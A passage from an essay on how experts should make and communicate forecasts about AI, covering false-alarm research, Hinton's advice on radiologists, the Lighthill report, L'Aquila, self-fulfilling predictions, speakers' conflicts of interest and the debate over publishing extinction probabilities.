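Tornado warnings offer some of the best evidence on repeated false alarms, because roughly three-quarters of those in the United States are false. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied data from 1986 to 2004 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where that share was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas.

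A later survey was more reassuring. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and reported in 2019 that the false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they took shelter. Residents also believed the warnings were more accurate than they were. The survey relied on people's accounts of their own behaviour, whereas Simmons and Sutter counted deaths but had to infer why people died. Together, the results suggest that L is above zero in some places but that people do not quickly stop listening to warnings.

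In a laboratory experiment published in 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked people to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. People made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high, but also when it was very low, since a system that almost never raises a false alarm will miss some freezing nights. Reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference.

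These findings are hard to apply to AI. A tornado warning comes from one agency and proves true or false within the hour. Warnings about AI come from rival speakers, often concern events many years away, and may never be clearly proven wrong. People might not hold a mistaken warning against anyone because they have forgotten it by the deadline, or they might blame every AI researcher for one person's exaggeration.

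### The advice to stop training radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now" (quoted in Markelius, Wright and colleagues, 2024, *The mechanisms of AI hype and its planetary and social costs*). He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He was both forecasting a capability and giving career advice, and the advice needed much more support.

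Both of Hinton's deadlines have passed. His forecast was partly right, since AI has become good at reading some kinds of scan. A Spanish radiologist quoted in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* says that AI performs about as well on emergency chest and bone images as a radiologist or an emergency doctor, but worse than a radiologist who specialises in those images. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

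The advice turned out to be badly wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade and still fell short of demand. Their caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026, 7,469 radiology posts were open, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days. The US government expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, against 3% for all occupations (Eadicicco, 2026, *This job has become the ultimate case study*). Demand remains high even though radiology accounts for 1,041 of the 1,357 AI medical devices that US regulators have approved.

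Some commentators draw conclusions that the Hinton case doesn't support. In its headline, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) contrasts his advice with a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. But technologists operate the scanners, and Hinton was talking about radiologists, the doctors who interpret the images.

Hinton's advice assumed that a radiologist's job is almost entirely reading scans. Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes carry out procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading. AI also made scans faster and cheaper, so doctors ordered more of them. For the advice to be sound, machines had to read scans better than people, insurers and regulators had to let the machines work alone, and demand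 for scans had to grow slowly enough that fewer doctors could meet it. To use invented numbers, if each condition had a 70% chance and the three were independent, the chance of all three would be 34%.

The threshold for giving the advice was probably higher than that. If Hinton was right, people who followed his advice would avoid years of wasted training. If he was wrong, patients would wait longer because of a shortage of doctors that would take years to fix. If the shortage is twice as bad as the wasted training, then B is 1 and C is 2, so he should have been more than 67% sure.

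It's much less clear how many people followed the advice. *Counting coins in the dark* (Seng, Breit and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,184 medical students in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, which asked what they believed put medical students off radiology. Lack of contact with patients was the most common answer, at 62%, and 396 students, or 33%, named AI. The paper says AI discouraged those 396 from a career in radiology, but the question didn't ask what put them off personally. Only 1.7% of the students at the participating universities responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views.

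Two other surveys covered students' own choices of specialty. *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* covers 101 students in São Paulo. Of the 26 who had considered radiology, 11 had dropped the idea because of AI. In *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, which covers 281 students, 9.6% said AI would change their choice, 56.6% said it would not, and the rest said it might.

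These surveys are good evidence that expectations about AI put some students off, but they cannot show how much of that was due to Hinton. The damage seems to have been limited, mainly because medical schools and most students ignored his advice. That hardly justifies giving it, because the students who did follow it lost a well-paid career. Hinton bore no comparable loss and later won a Nobel prize.

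### Broken promises and lost funding

Inflated promises can also harm people in the speaker's own field. In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research, partly because of bitter disagreements in the University of Edinburgh's AI department. In his 1973 report, he wrote that no part of the field had made discoveries that "produced the major impact that was then promised". He thought researchers had underestimated the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in possibilities as a problem gets larger, which made methods that worked on small problems useless on realistic ones.

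The British government then stopped supporting AI research at most universities. The cuts also affected people who had made no promises, and a sceptical researcher could lose a grant as easily as an enthusiast. In the 1972 survey of British and American computer scientists, the largest group already expected human-level AI to take more than fifty years. Markelius and colleagues attribute both of the field's "AI winters", the long periods when interest and investment collapsed, to promises that researchers failed to keep.

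Lighthill's report is another example of a harmful pessimistic forecast. He divided AI into practical automation, the study of the brain, and a middle category that included general-purpose robots. He expected researchers to abandon the middle category within 25 years, but they did not, and robotics became a large field. He also criticised chess programs for playing no better than human amateurs, and 24 years later Deep Blue beat the world champion. Lighthill was right, as Dreyfus had been, that existing methods were weak, but he wrongly expected that nothing would replace them.

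Nobody can say how much British science lost. The money might have paid for another decade of unproductive methods, or it might have kept together a group that found better ones. But the government based its decision on a forecast of failure as well as a record of disappointing results, so the optimists were not solely responsible for any loss.

### Credibility and distraction

Lighthill's report came after years of disappointment, but exaggeration might also damage trust as soon as people hear it. *The hype effect* describes an experiment that tested this on 622 people in the United States. Each watched one of ten video segments about AI in finance or self-driving cars. The videos differed in how much they exaggerated, whether they showed good or bad outcomes, and whether they came from a broadcaster, a scientific institution or a neutral source. Exaggeration had little direct effect on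 how credible viewers found scientists. Viewers who felt more anxious afterwards gave lower credibility ratings to scientists, journalists and news sources.

The experiment suggests that exaggerating does scientists little immediate harm. It could not measure the harm years later, when a prediction has failed, because the participants watched one video and had no such failure to remember. The finding about anxiety might matter for people who give frightening warnings. But the researchers did not assign participants to feel anxious, and those who already distrusted the news may have been more easily upset by it.

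The science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe feared that regulators would neglect AI's present harms, and an essay in Noema argues that talk of extinction could also distract the public and researchers. Even a well-founded warning may therefore do some harm.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to test whether narratives about existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, or how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

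Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not replicate this result. In every group, including the control group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

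This is good evidence that a reader can worry about both, though five headlines are far less exposure than months of news coverage. But the critics' claim also concerns regulators and researchers, who have to divide limited time and money between the two. If a ministry has ten AI specialists, each one it assigns full-time to extinction is unavailable to work on disinformation.

### False reassurance in L'Aquila

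The harms of silence and reassurance are harder to study, because people seldom notice a warning that nobody gave. The 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, is an exception. Early that year, hundreds of small tremors shook the city, and a laboratory technician named Giampaolo Giuliani alarmed residents by claiming he could predict earthquakes from radon gas. Seismologists had good reason to reject his method. On 31 March the government's advisory commission on major risks met in the city.

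Shortly before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, told a television reporter that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed when the reporter suggested that people relax with a glass of wine. Seismologists reject that reasoning, because a cluster of small tremors slightly raises the chance of a large earthquake. Six days later an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Relatives of some of the dead said their families had always gone outdoors after a tremor but stayed in that night because officials had told them not to worry.

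In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

No scientist could have predicted the earthquake, and the probability on any given day was very low. Evacuating a city for months at such odds would have been a serious mistake. But one night outdoors is a small hardship for a family, so C was small and the threshold for that precaution was low. The officials could have said that a large earthquake was unlikely, that they could not rule it out, and that people in old buildings might sensibly go outside after a strong tremor. Instead, De Bernardinis tried to correct one man's unfounded alarm with a confident prediction that was just as unfounded.

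A scientist who tells the public that AI cannot become dangerous for decades takes the same kind of risk. If people give up precautions because they believe her, she has helped leave them less protected.

### Whether early warnings helped the companies

Gary Marcus, who wants governments and companies to work much harder on AI safety, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that warnings about AI have already backfired. In his account, people who announced that AGI was near, and might destroy humanity, gave the AI companies free publicity. They helped make the companies rich and persuaded the White House that language models were vital to the nation. When Dario Amodei refused to let the US military use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous drones, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a contract with OpenAI instead. Marcus suggests that hype may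 be part of why Hegseth pushed so hard. He also fears that the public will stop listening before real AGI arrives.

One of his two arguments, that the warnings are premature because AGI was not close, has aged worse than the other. In a draft from the summer of 2025, he wrote that forecasts of AGI within two or three years did not pass "the sniff test", and that he saw no evidence of AI outcompeting human scientists except in menial work. About a year later, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. That makes "premature" much harder to defend, though it does not prove that AGI is near.

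The other part, that warnings strengthened the companies, doesn't depend on how close AGI is, because a true warning advertises a technology's power as well as a false one does. In the calculation, this is a cost that the speaker incurs either way. If it is called A, an expert should warn only when

p > (C + A) / (B + C).

With B = 100 and C = 5, setting A to 20 raises the threshold from 4.8% to 23.8%. If A were greater than 100, no warning would be worth giving, even if disaster were certain.

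Marcus offers little evidence about the size of A. Investors had other reasons to put money into AI, including products that hundreds of millions of people used, and generals would have wanted software that analyses intelligence even if they had never heard about extinction. His story about Hegseth is plausible, but a single episode can't show what would have happened without the warnings.

An early warning can also be sound. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals treat many suspected heart attacks that turn out to be false alarms, because sending home one real case is far worse. Criminal trials instead place the burden of proof on the prosecution, because the error to avoid there is a false conviction. Price concludes that anyone setting aside the risk of extinction from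 AI needs to be extremely sure. He criticises the journal *Nature* for dismissing such concerns in a 2023 editorial without showing that certainty.

His example of an unheeded warning is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. Months before its January 1986 launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in its booster rockets, told their managers that the seals could fail and kill the crew. The night before the launch, with freezing weather on the way, they argued for hours for a delay. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, then gave way when NASA officials objected. The seals failed and all seven astronauts died. NASA's managers had put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

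Price's rule works well against people who dismiss a danger as unlikely or unproved, but less well against Marcus, who takes the danger seriously and disputes its date and the effects of announcing it. A low bar for warnings also makes most sense when a false alarm does little harm. The Thiokol engineers were asking a few managers to wait for warmer weather, so a mistake would have delayed the launch only briefly. A researcher who tells the world that AGI is two years away can't know who will act on the message, or whether they will slow down or try to get there first.

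## Speakers with a stake and predictions that change the outcome

How people react to a forecast can affect whether it comes true. If a government hears that AGI is two years away and restricts the training of large models, AGI may arrive later than forecast, but if rival companies respond by doubling their spending, it may arrive sooner. Many people who make such forecasts run AI companies, own shares in them or raise money to campaign against the dangers, so they have reasons to prefer one reaction to the other. Some critics conclude that these predictions are more like advertising than science.

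### Véliz on prediction and power

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz makes the most general case of this kind in her book *Prophecy* (2026), which ranges from the oracle at Delphi to software that screens job applicants. She holds that there are no facts about the future, so a prediction is at best an educated guess, even though it is phrased as a description. In *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), she draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people often use sentences to do things rather than describe them. For example, an official marries a couple by pronouncing them married. Véliz thinks many predictions are veiled commands, such as "It's going to rain tomorrow," which usually means that the listener should take an umbrella.

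Véliz thinks that predictions about people, unlike forecasts of rain, tend to fulfil themselves, because people often change their behaviour when an authority tells them what will happen to them. If a financial agency announces that a country is heading for trouble, investors flee and cause the trouble. If hiring software rates an applicant as unemployable, and most employers use similar software, the applicant never gets a job, and the company selling the software can count its prediction as correct.

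Véliz applies the same reasoning to technology executives in *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), a podcast conversation about the book. In her view, an executive who says that everyone will soon use AI for everything is trying to sell AI rather than estimate a probability, and people who believe him will buy it for fear of missing out. In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, she calls such talk "marketing, not science" and advises people to treat predictions as "invitations for defiance".

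This argument explains why an executive's forecast can matter even if it is baseless, but it is less convincing about how often such forecasts come true. Véliz herself accepts that forecasts can be self-defeating as well as self-fulfilling, according to the summary of unSILOed's *Episode 657* (2026). She gives the example of Muhammad Ali, who predicted that his 1971 fight with Joe Frazier would be no contest. By her account, the taunt made Frazier fight harder, and Ali lost.

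Predictions about AI fall on both sides of her distinction between people and things. People's beliefs affect whether anyone pays for a larger model, but not whether the model works. In 1982 Japan's government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build intelligent computers that cost about $400 million. The forecast that such computers were coming alarmed Americans so much that a group of companies formed a research consortium and the Defense Department began a large programme of its own. The Japanese project still missed many of its goals.

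Véliz's charge about power is also too broad. The Philosopher's critical review *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026) quotes her as writing that even sincere predictions can "become power moves" because of their political influence. The reviewer, Martin Cohen, asks whether people trying to stop the bombing of civilians are wrong to be interested in worldly power. Anyone who gives a warning is trying to influence people, so influence alone doesn't make a prediction unethical. It is unethical for speakers to use that influence for their own benefit while appearing only to report what they know.

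Véliz also made a prediction when she told Green that AI much smarter than humans is still very far away. By her own argument, this is a guess, and it could persuade some listeners not to prepare.

### Accuracy when the announcement matters

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked when a public prediction can come true even though announcing it changes events. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes their answer and a related proof by Simon. Simon worked on the problem three years before his speech in Pittsburgh.

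Let x be the probability that a speaker announces, and f(x) the true probability once people have heard it. The announcement is accurate only if

x = f(x).

A square graph can illustrate Simon's argument. The horizontal axis shows the announced probability from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis shows the resulting probability on the same scale. The diagonal from bottom left to top right marks every accurate announcement, where the two probabilities are equal. A line showing people's reactions starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If people's reactions change without jumps, the line is unbroken and must touch the diagonal, so at least one accurate announcement exists.

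Suppose an AI system has a 60% chance of causing a disaster if nobody takes precautions, and people take more precautions the higher the probability they hear. If a forecaster announces a probability x, let the resulting chance of disaster be f(x) = 0.6 − 0.4x. The announcement is accurate when x = 0.6 − 0.4x, which gives an x of about 0.43.

Suppose instead that investors will fund a project only if an expert tells them it has at least a 50% chance of success. The project has a 90% chance of success with their money and a 10% chance without it. Then f(x) is 0.1 when x is below 0.5, and 0.9 otherwise.

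| Probability announced | Resulting chance of the disaster | Resulting chance that the project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 10% |
| 43% | 43% | 10% |
| 60% | 36% | 90% |
| 90% | 24% | 90% |

If an expert announces the 60% chance of disaster she privately calculated, her warning reduces the chance to 36%, so her figure overstates the danger. If the disaster doesn't happen, critics may call the warning a false alarm, even though it reduced the danger. She may also be tempted to exaggerate. Announcing 43% would be accurate, because the danger would then be 43%, while announcing certain disaster would cut it to 20%. The exaggeration would protect people this time, but it would be a lie, and people who found out might ignore her next warning.

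A forecaster whose prediction could change the outcome can give two probabilities, such as 60% if nobody takes precautions and 20% if everyone takes all of them. People's reactions to the forecast don't make either figure false. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a familiar example, the temperatures that climate scientists project for different levels of pollution.

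The investment case has two accurate answers, 10% and 90%. Both have an expected Brier score of 0.09, so the score gives the expert no reason to prefer either. If she says 90% and the project succeeds, she was accurate, but she would have been just as accurate if she had said 10% and the investors had kept their money. She therefore needs another reason for her choice, such as whether the project would be good for people, and she is responsible for that choice. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), which is partly about future AI systems that might act as forecasters, suggests that such a system should prefer accurate answers with good results to those with bad ones.

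Sometimes no public forecast can be accurate. If a government prevents a disaster whenever it is given a forecast of 50% or more, and otherwise does nothing, a high forecast makes the disaster unlikely and a low one makes it likely. Simon's proof does not apply here because the government's reaction jumps at 50%.

How far a real forecast can shift events is a separate matter. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a simple formula for a forecast that pulls the true probability towards itself:

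new probability = αx + (1 − α)p.

Here p is the probability before the announcement, and α measures how strongly the announcement affects it, from 0 for no effect to 1 for complete control. Suppose an executive announces an 80% chance of something that had a 30% chance. If α is 0.1, the chance rises to 35%, and he has exaggerated. If α is 0.9, it rises to 75%, and he will look nearly right. Véliz's claim that predictions about people tend to fulfil themselves implies that α is often large. It probably is large for predictions of a bank run, but there is no comparable measurement for forecasts of AGI.

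### Talk of inevitability

A forecaster who calls AGI inevitable claims that people's reactions will not change the outcome. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this idea to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who wrote in 1983 that a radical, technology-driven transformation of humanity was bound to happen. Ten years later he added a social reason, arguing that superintelligent machines would give their owners such an advantage that people would do anything to build them first.

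Fisher and Severini argue that to justify expecting AGI soon, someone must show that intelligence is possible outside biology, that people can recognise it, that the pattern of past technological change will continue, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Someone who calls AGI inevitable must be certain of all four. Yet the belief may help bring AGI about even if it is poorly grounded. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. This resembles the investment case, in which confidence attracts the money that justifies it.

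Some evidence suggests that politicians pick up the idea. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which industry witnesses often treated AI's development as unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal argued that pausing it was unfeasible. But a transcript can't show whether the witnesses persuaded him. He could have reached the same conclusion by considering competition from other countries.

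*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds the same assumption in essays by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman describes a path from melted sand to computer chips to intelligent machines, but leaves out the companies that chose each step and could have chosen otherwise.

Campaigners against AI risk can make the same mistake. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) criticises them, along with people who want to accelerate AI and some academic critics of the industry, for treating AI's path as already fixed. The criticism applies to someone who says that AI will kill everyone whatever anybody does, but not to someone who says that this will probably happen unless governments intervene, since a call for intervention makes sense only if the path can change.

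Calling an outcome inevitable can also provoke resistance. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a study of prediction markets and elections, concludes that forecasts are most likely to be self-defeating when the favoured side grows complacent or the trailing side mobilises. A claim that nobody can stop AGI might discourage a regulator from trying, but it might also bring opponents of AI into politics.

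Pessimistic predictions about AI can also be self-fulfilling. After Lighthill's report, the British government cut funding that might have helped prove him wrong. Anyone who predicts a technology will never work should consider whether the prediction will lead people to stop working on it.

### Deep hype and the money behind AGI

Fisher and Severini focus mainly on what people assume about history, while Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, examines how hype attracts investment. He defines deep hype as long-lasting overpromising in which the speaker predicts a transformation of civilisation at some vague future time, so nobody can check the promise now. Ordinary hype ends in disappointment when the product arrives, but deep hype can keep attracting investment because its promoters can describe AGI as imminent when they want money and distant when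 someone asks for results.

Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, in what was then the largest funding round by any private technology company. Belsunces Gonçalves says the round's explicit purpose was to pay for AGI research.

Like Marcus, he thinks warnings help AI companies. His reason is that they make developers look like responsible guardians of a dangerous power. He also points out that some developers sell a remedy. Altman's company is trying to build AGI, and another of his ventures, Worldcoin, offers an identity and payment system for a world transformed by AI.

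The account is persuasive about vagueness. People who disagree about what AGI means can all invest in it, and no result will clearly disappoint them. The account is weaker on motive, because the funding figures show that investors paid, but not how far promises of AGI persuaded them. Belsunces Gonçalves says that shifting forecasts often reflect funding cycles, but doesn't compare the dates of the forecasts and the funding.

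Some of Belsunces Gonçalves's examples don't fit his definition. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. "AGI" needs a definition, but the deadline is only two years away. Belsunces Gonçalves also declares AGI "not technically feasible", although he reports that researchers disagree about this. He criticizes others for unsupported forecasts, so he should support his own better.

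### A charge from inside AI safety

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, who had worked on AI safety, made a similar accusation against people in her own field, calling the widespread prediction of AGI within about twenty years a scam. She began with an organisation that said AGI would probably arrive in that time but kept many of its reasons secret, because publishing them might help others to build it sooner. Secrecy might be sensible if the reasons were good, but an organisation with no good reasons could say the same thing, so outsiders learned very little from the claim.

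Taylor thought several pressures favoured early dates. Optimistic projects attract more funding. In 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that his team would simulate a human brain by 2019. The European Union later gave the resulting project a very large grant, but the project produced no such simulation. Fear of a rival also favours early dates. Taylor compared talk of an AI race to the "missile gap", the US Air Force's false claim that the Soviet Union had more missiles.

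She also thought the field punished its doubters. Hubert Dreyfus recalled that AI researchers at MIT "dared not be seen having lunch with me". More recently, leading researchers told the critic Gary Marcus that it was easy to say what deep learning could not do and that he should offer a solution. Taylor replied that a criticism can be correct even if the critic has no alternative. If only people with their own plan for AGI may criticise such plans, the public will hear mostly from people who think some plan will work.

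She thought most of these people were deceiving themselves rather than lying, and she called her evidence suggestive, not conclusive. "Scam" is therefore a poor word for it because, as one reader objected, it implies fraud when the argument supports only a charge of bias. The reader added that many of the people predicting AGI soon worked for nonprofits or universities, not companies. But nonprofits need donors, who may give more to prevent a disaster that seems close.

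There has since been no sign of the bias she described, at least among forecasters generally. If pressure for early dates had dominated, AI should have progressed more slowly than people predicted, but from 2024 to 2026 it mostly progressed faster. This doesn't prove that AGI will arrive within her twenty years, which end in 2039. It also doesn't excuse the organisation that kept its reasons secret, because its claim was no easier to check.

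### What speakers gain and lose

Financial interest could explain the promises of AGI, but some people have issued warnings and acted against their own financial interest. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, and Amodei called for a slowdown and then delayed training the company's next model. These actions are better evidence of sincerity than statements alone, because someone who did not believe the warnings would have had less reason to act this way.

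Amodei's case is more ambiguous than Coxon's. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, suspects that some chief executives ask for regulation because it would protect them from new competitors. A slowdown that applied to everyone would also hurt a leading company less than slowing down alone. The delay in training was commercially useful too, since it was partly meant to protect the model from theft. None of this shows that Amodei is insincere, but it does mean that his warnings are not simply statements against his own interest. Even Coxon may have gained something, since people who resign in protest can win attention and esteem.

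Warnings can also create legal risks for companies. In November 2026, according to Claims Journal, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models. The nonprofits cite statements by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. Two months earlier, the Associated Press reported, chatbot subscribers had sued four AI companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. A warning meant only as publicity would therefore be risky, although the leaders may not have foreseen these suits.

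The fall in AI shares that autumn is much weaker evidence, and doesn't show that the warnings cost the companies anything. Reuters attributed the sharp drop on 5 November to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and the effect of the midterm elections on data centre construction.

People who play down AI can have a stake too. Jensen Huang, who dismissed the risk of extinction, runs a company that sells AI chips. An academic who has spent years arguing that AI is overrated has a reputation to protect. If such interests are a reason for caution about forecasts of AGI, they are equally a reason for caution about denials.

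### Testimony, argument and disclosure

A speaker's motive affects how strongly a prediction counts as evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will do most office work by 2030, and then hears an expert say that it will. If the expert is disinterested and would say this 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, the listener should raise the estimate to about 79%. An expert who sells office software might say it 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, in which case the listener should raise the estimate only to about 34%.

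This calculation holds even if the seller believes every word, as Taylor thought most forecasters did. It depends on how likely she would be to say the same thing if it were false. With these figures, her statement is much stronger evidence when she says that AI will *not* do most office work by 2030, because she would seldom say that if it were false. Her denial should lower the estimate from 30% to about 10%.

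An argument is different because listeners may be able to check it. An electrician who sells smoke alarms has a reason to say that a house's wiring is dangerous, but the wiring may still be dangerous, and the owner can ask someone else to inspect it. Similarly, outsiders can repeat a benchmark or question a trend line without trusting the company that published it. People who reject an argument only because its author profits from it may ignore something true.

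Speakers with a stake in a prediction may also know more than others. In *When tech bros predict the future boo loudly*, Warburton shares Véliz's suspicion of predictions by executives such as Huang and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, but grants that these executives are much more likely than the public to know what technology will do next. In Todd's comparison of forecasts, the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, as their interests would suggest, but they erred less than people with less at stake, so an audience that ignored them would have been worse informed.

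In practice, though, arguments about AI often depend on testimony. Outsiders cannot repeat a test on an unreleased model, and a company can choose its own test, as OpenAI did for its research intern, or publish only its best results. A speaker's motives matter more when she controls more of the evidence.

Disclosure helps with part of this problem. If a forecaster says that she owns shares in an AI company, or that her campaign depends on donors who fear AI, listeners know to give her word less weight, though they still have to guess how much less. Disclosure doesn't remove her bias or reveal evidence that an AI company has kept private. Outside evaluators with access to the company's models can supply some of that evidence, provided the company doesn't control what they publish.

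Disclosing a stake also doesn't stop a forecast from changing events. Suppose the expert in the investment case says that the project has a 90% chance of success and discloses that she owns part of it. If investors still believe her, they will pay for the project, and her forecast will be accurate only because they did. She should also tell them that the chance is 90% with their money and 10% without it. They can then consider whether they want the project to succeed, whereas the 90% figure alone would have encouraged them to assume that it would.

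## How confidence should be stated in public

An expert who has disclosed her interests still has to decide how confident to sound. This is easy when the evidence is good, because she can give a probability and point to the record behind it. When the evidence is weak, as it is for predictions of human extinction, some people want her to give a probability anyway, while others think any number would mislead.

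### The case against odds of catastrophe

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on figures like Evan Hubinger's 10%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years, and everyone asking for the evidence. They think people forget to ask when the subject is AI because probabilities usually come from a sound method, so any percentage seems to have come from one.

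An insurer can justify her estimate of a driver's accident risk with the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing the class takes judgement, but a different choice might change her estimate by only 20% or so. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

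Scientists can also calculate a probability from a tested theory. Nobody has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but researchers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory of AI. Some forecasters estimate how much computing AGI would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates can't be used to predict whether people could control AGI.

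That leaves personal judgement, and experts' judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them said 1% or less.

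Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good record on other questions is little reason to trust a forecaster's estimates of rare dangers. Two forecasters answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that she says 1% whenever the true probability is lower, so she hugely exaggerates some rare dangers. This affects only one question in a hundred and adds at most 0.0001 to her expected Brier score on each of those. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would have the better score.

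The number is so large partly because they have the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck can hide the difference in their skill. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough. Nobody will answer that many either, so the argument holds for estimates of around 1% or less. It is weaker against an estimate of 10%, because on the same assumptions a forecaster who never went below 10% would probably fall behind after about 800 shared questions, which a diligent person could answer in a few years. But a good score on elections and wars would still not prove that a forecaster could judge the risk of extinction.

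Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy. They largely accept the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that a unique event can have a probability, and they don't want forecasters to stop publishing. They object when a government restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, based on a probability estimate that it cannot justify to those people.

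### Why leaving out the number does not solve the problem

People who refuse to give a number still have to judge the risk. A minister who decides against restricting AI has judged the danger too small, or too hard to reduce, to justify restrictions, even if she hasn't stated a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and "likely" is also a judgement of probability about the same unprecedented event. A reader fairly objected under the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides, although Narayanan and Kapoor promised to argue for their claim in a later essay.

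They also advise anyone who does use the tournament's figures to prefer the superforecasters', because trained forecasters usually do better than specialists. But in Todd's comparison with the record since then, superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress more than AI experts did. This removes a reason for preferring the superforecasters' lower figures for extinction, though it doesn't show that the experts' figures are right.

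Words are also less precise than they seem. Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, a commentary on how climate scientists describe uncertainty, cites research in which readers assigned a wide range of numbers to the same verbal terms. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people interpret numbers differently too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% and called herself an optimist, which bewildered experts. But her listeners knew her estimate and could argue about whether it was alarming. If she had said "a serious risk", they would have had to guess the estimate first.

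Giving a number also makes it harder to change one's mind unnoticed. Someone who goes from "a real risk" to "a serious risk" can say she meant the same thing all along, but she would have to explain a move from 5% to 20%.

Both sides can agree that a bare percentage leaves out how good the evidence is. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser on why two forecasts with the same probability may call for different decisions. A 10% chance based on thousands of cases is unlikely to change much next year, while a 10% chance based on a hunch could easily become 1% or 40%. Experts can tell listeners how good the evidence behind their forecasts is, and climate scientists have a system for doing so.

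### How climate scientists separate likelihood from confidence

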